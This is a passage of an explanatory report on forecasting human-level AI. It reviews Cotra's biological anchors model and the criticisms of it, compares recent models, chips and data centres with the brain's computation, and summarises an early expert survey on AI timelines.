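That is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Training AlphaStar cost about $1 million, so if the anchor were right as it stands, a company could have trained a transformative network in 2020 for about $10 million.

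Cotra considered this far too low and multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get 10²⁷. Her main reason was that neural networks need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Babies also have a head start, perhaps including an inborn grasp of faces and of how objects behave. Paul Christiano also compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial versions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

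She then reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some company would already have spent the money, because the profits would be enormous. She ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP already used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of values between that and 10²⁷, which moved the anchor's median to 10²⁸. The argument relies on a strong assumption, that companies would recognise the opportunity before anyone had demonstrated it. But her doubts about the original figure were justified. By 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and PaLM did not transform the economy.

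### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra put most weight on three anchors that start from the brain's computing speed. She assumed a transformative network would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of human-speed thought. This is ten times Carlsmith's figure, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolution's. In existing networks, the number of parameters is proportional to the computation needed to run them. That ratio gave her about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

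Larger networks need more training examples, and some kinds of example take longer than others:

training compute = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

Experiments with language models suggested that the number of training examples a network needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A network ten times as large would therefore need about six times as many examples.

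Cotra calls the seconds per example the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. The effect is clear at once when a network predicts the next word of a text, but may take years to appear when it manages a research project. Cotra found anything from one second to several years plausible, and this was her largest source of uncertainty.

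She worked through a small case, a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that it would need about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. A person takes about an hour to learn a game, so each example lasts 3,600 seconds, and by her formula a network of this size needs about 65 billion examples:

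10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 2020 prices, that would have cost about $200 million. Cotra thought the expense explained why nobody had done it.

The case for long horizons depends on this kind of learning. The standard training method adjusts a network in the same simple way after every example, and decades of use had not made it much more efficient. People, by contrast, can reason about what they have just learned. Cotra suspected that evolution had produced this ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. To give a network the same ability, engineers might have to use meta-learning, which here means training it on many complete examples of mastering a difficult skill.

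Cotra also saw ways to keep the horizon short. Human supervisors can reward actions they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Engineers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train each step separately. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast reactions made up for its mediocre strategy. She thought short horizons would be enough for a lot of customer service, routine programming and research assistance.

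### The genome and evolution

Kurzweil had argued that the genome's small size shows the brain's design is simple. Cotra's genome anchor uses the same fact to estimate the number of parameters at 750 million, one for each byte of human DNA. It combines this estimate with the brain-based figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and training examples that last between one and 32 years.

She doubted that engineers could soon design anything so compact. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, whereas parameters in ordinary networks take part in 1 to 100. She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size were all that mattered, training the video-game learner would have cost less than $3 million, yet researchers had tried to build such systems and failed.

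The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average animal computed no more than a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra thought that 10⁴¹ FLOP, the estimate for evolution, would probably be more than enough. Evolution used far larger populations than the search required, and animals often survived by luck. On this estimate, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons. Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or a smaller anchor would be enough, and for the remaining 10% she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

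| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of DNA, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
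| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and the medians span thirteen powers of ten. Multiplying the middle values of her inputs gives totals 2 to 20 times higher than her medians for the three brain-sized networks. That discrepancy is small compared with the factor of ten million between the short and long horizons.

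Moravec had asked how much computation it would take to run a brain. The medium-horizon figure is for training such a network, and it equals the computation needed to run the finished network at human speed for about 100 billion years.

### When somebody could afford it

In 2020 nobody could buy more than a minute fraction of that amount. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap, which Epoch AI summarises:

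- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Together, these trends multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.5 each year. Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

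A rough calculation gives a result close to her answer. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. Growth of 2.5 times a year would close that gap in 29 years, in 2049.

### The dispute over the brain as a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines arguing with a series of forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988, who wrongly expects human-level AI around 2010. The example is a little unfair, because Moravec's later account of his 1988 forecast gives 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer, and 2010 makes sense only for a much more expensive one.

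Yudkowsky objects to the method, whatever year it gives. He thinks brains and AI systems use their resources in completely different ways, so comparing their FLOP is as mistaken as comparing their power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that the computation an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem, and that a good enough idea could reduce it by any amount. In his view, Cotra repeated Moravec's error with a number about ten trillion times larger.

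The comparison with electricity weakens Cotra's forecast less than it appears to, because more power does not make a program learn better, whereas researchers had measured how networks improve with more computation, parameters and data. Cotra used those measurements to estimate how much training a network of a given size would need. But she based the size at which a network should reach human abilities on the brain, and the objection is sound on this point, since nobody had shown that a network as large as a brain would be as capable as one.

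Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates, including her median of 2050, were too late because researchers would probably find a better method before anyone could afford her enormous training runs. He offered few dates of his own, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 article about the dispute, mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

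Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra did not make, such as that transformative AI would come from enlarging the networks of 2020, or that the computing estimates alone determined the date. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful for setting limits. He argued that if even a crude and wasteful method becomes affordable this century, transformative AI will probably arrive by then, whichever method works first. He added that people with other reasons to expect it sooner need not change their minds because of the model.

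This defence supports the claim about the century better than it supports the median of 2050. The date when a wasteful method becomes affordable is the latest that transformative AI should arrive, so a best guess should be earlier. Cotra partly agreed. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model gave too little probability to transformative AI by distant dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She also thought it gave too much probability to the near future, because of obstacles such as regulation.

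### The revision of 2022

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Epoch AI lists her forecast as 97% by 2100 in a comparison of published forecasts, compared with 78% in the original model.

The main reason was that she now required less of the system. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because such systems could quickly help to build better ones. If they made the field ten times as productive, ten years of work would take one. AI researchers write a lot of code and can test it quickly, so training with short horizons might be enough for this job, and the system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person.

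One critic replied that AI research also needs computing power, so automating the researchers would not speed it up as much as Cotra supposed. Others questioned why her probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that developers were increasing their spending faster than they could sustain, and that she expected progress to slow if the boom had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s.

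The 2022 Chinchilla study had also complicated the model. It found that the number of training examples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed. If the brain determines the size of the network, the network then needs more training, and human-level AI arrives later. Some people discussing her revision thought this was backwards, because more efficient training should bring human-level AI closer.

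One commenter argued that evolution may have favoured large brains that learn from little data, because a brain can get more experience only by living longer. Engineers can collect more data relatively cheaply, so they might match human abilities with a much smaller network. This argument is more specific than Yudkowsky's because it gives a reason why the brain's size in particular should be misleading. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that larger networks learn more from each example, and that learning quickly is most of what makes people intelligent. The supply of data is also limited. One estimate put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens, while Cotra's median network needed about 22 trillion examples, though they need not all be text.

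### Six years of evidence

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but had not allowed for longer training runs, which also increased total computation. The computation available for the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year.

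Their worst error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. They had expected better methods to make each FLOP about 30% more productive every year, but the measured improvement was about 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from different years until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation to do so.

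| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Time for the computation needed to halve |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Software for a class of optimisation problems, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months |
| Six fields of computing, in a 2013 study by Grace | 13 to 36 months |
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 2 to 3 years |
| A newer estimate cited in the 2022 discussion | About 12 months |
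| Epoch AI's figure, as Crox used it in 2025 | About 8 months |

Cotra had deliberately chosen a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown measured because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on a fixed image test but could not test ideas on a transformative network that did not yet exist. Her worry was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later studies found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room for improvement. Even the newest estimate is still uncertain because it depends so heavily on the choice of task.

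Crox found that effective compute, the product of growth in computation and improvement in algorithms, had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only 2.5-fold. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and ignoring any limits on growth.

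| Anchor | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2047 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2066 | 2037 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the medium-horizon date from 2049 to 2035. Crox got a similar result, 2030, when he put all the measured figures into Davidson's model.

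The faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The six dates span 33 years in the first column and only 12 in the second. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the original forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that 2050 looked too late and that better ideas would keep reducing the computation required. But he expected a new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and so far progress has come from larger training runs and steady improvements to existing methods, much as her model assumed. The largest exception came around 2024, when developers began to let systems do much more computation while answering a question. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change isn't big enough to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

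His claim that the anchors carry no information remains unsettled, because nobody has trained a transformative network and found out how much compute it takes. But some anchors can be tested as effective compute reaches the medians in the table. It passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and economic growth has not risen tenfold, so that median was probably too low, as Cotra suspected. Effective compute should reach the next median, the short-horizon anchor's, in about 2028.

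Astral Codex Ten considers that anchor already disproved, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human level. This confuses two kinds of horizon. The figure of hours comes from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a system needs in training. A system trained on short examples may learn to do long tasks, which was one of her reasons for taking short horizons seriously.

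Two earlier critics had identified the weakness in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that it was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that she was overconfident because she used single values for halving times that could vary widely and change over the years. Her model gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. A range of halving times that included the rates measured since her forecast would have made that chance much higher.

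The corrected date of about 2031 has a similar weakness, since it requires effective compute to keep growing 10.7-fold a year for another five years. Part of that growth came from larger budgets and longer training runs, which cannot increase indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Cotra's own median is now earlier than 2040.

Cotra's model also leaves out deliberate attempts to slow AI down. One commenter on her 2022 revision thought this might matter more than any of its inputs, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and governments could easily control them. If regulation delayed progress by 20 years, even a correct estimate of the training compute would give the wrong date.

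## Neural networks and computers measured against the brain, 2019 to 2026

Cotra's assumptions implied that training a brain-sized network would remain unaffordable for many years. Some companies were more optimistic and announced plans to build such a network or a machine large enough to hold one.

### Promises of brain-sized networks

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, said the company was testing whether a neural network about as large as the human brain could learn to be an AGI. He thought OpenAI was "five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, short of being able to build one, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*. GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had 1.5 billion parameters. A model 100,000 times as large would have 1.5 × 10¹⁴, which is within Carlsmith's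 range for the number of synapses in the brain. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, expected any group that relied on a single view of how thinking works to fail.

In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, Toon and Knowles (2022) promised that the British chip company would deliver a machine by 2024 that would exceed the brain's number of parameters. They called it the Good computer, after Jack Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines more intelligent than people. It would cost about $120 million, run at more than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and support networks of 500 trillion parameters. Knowles told AIwire (2022) that the largest networks of the day had around a trillion parameters, two or three orders of magnitude fewer than the brain. Another chip maker, Cerebras, said its hardware would allow "brain-scale" networks of 120 trillion parameters,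 according to TechRadar's *The world's largest chip is creating AI networks larger than the human brain*.

Graphcore missed its deadline. The Japanese company SoftBank bought it in July 2024, and people who spoke to Jon Peddie Research said the Good computer was "far from ready". OpenAI stopped publishing the size of its main models with GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders can't tell how close it has come to 100 trillion parameters. No leading model whose size is public is anywhere near that number.

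The main reason is the cost of training. Graphcore's planned machine could have run a network of 100 trillion parameters at up to 50,000 tokens a second. But training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to run the network and 4 to work out the corrections. The Chinchilla study found that a network makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10¹⁴ parameters, that comes to:

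6 FLOP × 10¹⁴ parameters × (20 × 10¹⁴) tokens = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the Good computer would have needed about 3,800 years. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. By the same rule, a network trained with that much computation should have only about two trillion parameters. A company that used the same amount of computation to train a brain-sized network could train it on so little text that it would probably perform worse than a smaller one.

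Developers slowed the growth of pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to the better returns from training models to reason step by step. Developers also spent heavily on experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thought a company should make sure it had the right algorithm before paying for a very large training run.

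### Learning, connections and speed

Machines have passed the brain on some measures and are still far behind on others. The table uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of learning. Mistral Large 4 is a language model from the French company Mistral, Rubin is a recent Nvidia chip, and Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

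| Measure | Machine | Brain | Machine compared with brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPT-4: 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 times as much |
| Training compute | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 times as much |
| Connections | Mistral Large 4: 1.05 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | About a hundredth to a thousandth |
| Speed of one running model | Mistral Large 4: about 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About a hundredth |
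| Speed of one chip | Rubin: 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4 times as fast |
| Speed of a whole data centre | Colossus 2: 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.5 million times as fast |

The training compute figures are estimates, because developers rarely disclose enough to calculate them exactly. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the size of the network and its data where it can, or on the number of chips and the length of the training run. For some other models it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

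The uncertainty about the brain is much larger. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to between 5 and 50,000 lifetimes. Machines have therefore passed the brain on this measure across the whole range, and only much higher estimates of the brain's computation would reverse that result. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used a two-thousandth of that.

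Training on this scale has also become routine. GPT-4's original training took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 runs of that size every month by December 2025. On the central estimate, that is nearly 500 human lifetimes of learning a month.

At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years of learning. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $490 million. The training run used about 56,000 times as much energy as the brain does in those 32 years, and performed 500 times as much computation.

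Today's models are furthest behind the brain in their number of connections. Mistral Large 4 would need 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match the brain's number of synapses. Memory is no longer the obstacle it was for earlier brain simulations. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips has 12,000 terabytes of fast memory. At one byte per synapse, that is enough for at least a dozen brain-sized networks.

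The speed of a running model depends on how many of its parameters it uses at a time. Mistral Large 4 uses about 49 billion of them for each token, less than 5% of the total. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the calculation is:

49 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 FLOP × 100 tokens a second ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Yet at 100 tokens a second, a model can write fluently roughly 30 times as fast as a person speaks, using about a hundredth of the brain's estimated computation. Some of the difference comes from the other work a brain does, such as seeing and controlling the body. The difference also supports Carlsmith's caution about treating his estimate as a minimum, at least for tasks that involve only text.

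### Chips, data centres and 20 watts

Nvidia's figures for the 100-megawatt site work out to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip at 16-bit precision and 2,500 watts per chip, including the rest of the equipment. One Rubin chip is therefore about four times as fast as a brain on the central estimate and uses 125 times as much power. The B300, from Nvidia's previous generation, runs at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and uses 1,900 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

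On these numbers, the brain does about 30 times as much computation per joule as a Rubin chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is closer to 30% a year. At those rates, chips would catch up with the brain in 10 to 13 years.

That answer depends on how precise the arithmetic has to be. Chips do less precise calculations much faster, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough for synapses. The brain's efficiency advantage over Rubin falls from about 30-fold at 16 bits to 7-fold at 8 bits, and to less than 4-fold at 4 bits, using the chip's rating for training. Engineers can't gain much more this way, since there is little precision left to give up. The answer depends even more on the estimate of how much computation the brain needs. If the brain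 needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, Rubin is already about three times as efficient at 16 bits, and if it needs 10¹⁷, Rubin is about 3,000 times less efficient.

A chip's rated speed also leaves out memory and communication. According to a summary in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Comparisons in FLOP/s can therefore miss much of the improvement in hardware.

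Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1,475,000 H100 chips in Epoch AI's figures from late 2026. Multiplying by the H100's rated speed gives:

1,475,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

On the central estimate, that is the speed of 1.5 million brains. Colossus 2's computers have 1,246 megawatts of electrical capacity, not counting cooling, which is enough to power 62 million brains. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, the site has the speed of 1.5 brains. A single site has therefore reached a level that Dettmers thought computers might not reach this century. He was thinking more of what an ordinary buyer could afford than of a building full of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, but the building's total speed is what matters to a company that wants to train one very capable system.

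Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the programming company Cursor and the site's owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as users of this computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Epoch AI found that the record computing speed at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, use two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware. If the seven-month doubling continues, a single site will reach that speed in early 2029.

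### What the extra computation has bought

Training GPT-4 took more computation than the central estimate for a human lifetime, yet the result was far from human-level AI. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long.

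That is an increase of at least 270-fold in about three years. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, training compute grew only 24-fold over the same period, from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Better algorithms, training in reasoning and more computation while answering must account for much of the improvement. None of the improvement coincided with a model passing the brain on any measure.

Mathematics shows a similar jump. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult, original problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but corrections can't explain a difference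 that large.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how a system learns. It puts the system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The foundation's own *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores from the same day:

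- 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and is the same for every company's model.
- 99.9% with a harness that lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing what it keeps in view.

The first score is the fair one for comparing models, while the second is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra with the right software. A 37-point gap from software alone means that much of what a system can do depends on how it handles its memory, which parameter and FLOP counts don't measure.

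*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists other recent work by AI systems. One system translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Most of the work listed took a lot of expensive computation.

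### Where the systems fall short

The same systems remain unreliable at ordinary work. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, a failure rate few employers would accept from their staff. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of working with a computer's programs and browser, up from 65.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75.

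In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it sets for employees, though those two topped its index of AI capabilities. This may be the most informative result about human-level AI, because benchmark problems usually have a clear statement and a known answer, while an employee's tasks often have neither. However, it covers only one research organisation's work, judged by a standard that Epoch AI chose itself.

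Models also learn from far more examples than people do. Epoch AI puts the training of Llama 3.1-405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that means about 15.6 trillion tokens:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.56 × 10¹³

A person reading at the speed used in Cotra's comparison for GPT-3 would need 156,000 years to read Llama's training text. This comparison understates how efficiently the model learns, since a child also learns from seeing, hearing and touching things, and Llama learned far more facts than any person knows. But people become fluent and competent with thousands of times less text, and nobody has trained a network from scratch to do the same.

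A human employee gets better at a job over months without anyone arranging it. When a model's parameters are fixed, anything it learns while working exists only in the text it is currently processing. That information is lost when a new session starts, unless a program saved notes and supplies them again.

### Missing algorithms or more scaling

One explanation is that the brain has a better way of learning, which nobody has found yet. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that today's networks use data so inefficiently that they will never beat people at everything, however large they become. It leaves out robotics, which it considers limited by hardware. It predicts that a few papers could describe the brain's learning algorithm, and that engineers would have it running at scale within ten years of publication. When a reader asked how likely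 the claims were to be true, the author answered only that the chance was at least 10%.

If this is right, hardware is already plentiful and the right algorithm could produce human-level AI fairly suddenly. A reader of the post objected that hardware was still short, because each neuron connects to thousands of others while a transistor connects to perhaps ten. This objection matters for copying the brain's wiring, but it is much weaker if a computer only has to do the same work, since one data centre now runs at the speed of a million brains on the central estimate. Another reader agreed that an algorithm was missing but doubted that AGI would use the brain's.

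The other explanation is that the gaps will close as developers keep scaling up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

If the trend lasts until the end of the decade, effective compute will rise about a thousandfold. Developers may also be able to replace scarce human text with data that models produce by acting in simulations and the real world. But according to the report, it is just as possible that the current approach will reach its limits by 2030.

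Scaling has the better record of improving reliability. Time horizons and test scores have risen steadily for years without a new theory of learning, and each generation of models has made fewer of the mistakes that critics found in the previous one. Errors may not become rare enough for unsupervised work, but so far there is no sign that the improvement stops at a particular level.

The evidence on data efficiency, however, favours the view that today's models lack a better learning method, not just size. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses and about 10⁹ seconds in which to train them, or 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Llama has 39 tokens of text for every parameter. Today's models are thus much smaller than brains but learn from far more data. A larger network might need less data, but the formula that the Chinchilla study fitted to its results suggests that size alone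 would not close the gap. By that formula, even an infinitely large network would still need about a ninth as much text to predict words equally well, while people manage with thousands of times less. Extending the formula that far is risky, since nobody has tested it on anything near the size of a brain.

Developers may not need that method, though. They have to train a model inefficiently only once, and can then copy it as often as they like. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a system that learned slowly in training can still learn quickly in a new environment. The inefficiency would matter most in work where examples are rare and each takes months to play out, such as running a company or directing a research programme.

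The two explanations also overlap. Genewein and colleagues note that most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency has come from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, so the missing methods could arrive gradually as part of the trend. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that learning on the job might improve this way, through better tools for saving and retrieving what a model has found out. It is not yet known whether saved notes can replace the skill people build slowly through practice.

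Brockman's 2019 hypothesis that a brain-sized network could learn to be an AGI remains untested. Training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters in the standard way would take about 2,400 times as much computation as training Grok 4 did. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would reach the necessary level in about 2031. The run would also need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than 600 times the estimated 3.2 trillion tokens of public text available in 2022.

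## Surveys of experts and Bostrom's later forecasts, 2012 to 2026

In 1998, Bostrom made his forecast by extending the trend in computer speed until it reached an estimate for the brain. Between November 2012 and May 2013, he and Müller instead asked about 550 people in the field when they expected AI to reach human level (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

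The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought these would attract some people and annoy others. Respondents assumed that science would continue without a major disruption, then named the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table gives the median answers.

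| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
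| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The often-quoted combined median of 2040 depends heavily on the second group, who were attending conferences about building general AI and supplied 42% of the replies. The medians of the other three groups fall between 2048 and 2050. The combined figures also leave out anyone who answered "never", which 4% did for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Counting them would make the 90% date later than 2075.

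People who think the question is confused may not reply to a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, to check whether non-response had skewed the results, and three replied. Two of the three expected human-level machines earlier than their group did, but three people are too few to show whether the results were skewed.

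The survey also asked which lines of research would contribute most. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (48%), ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large collections of data (36%). The last three mattered most over the next decade. Nearly half of the general AI group chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approach respondents favoured and the dates they gave.

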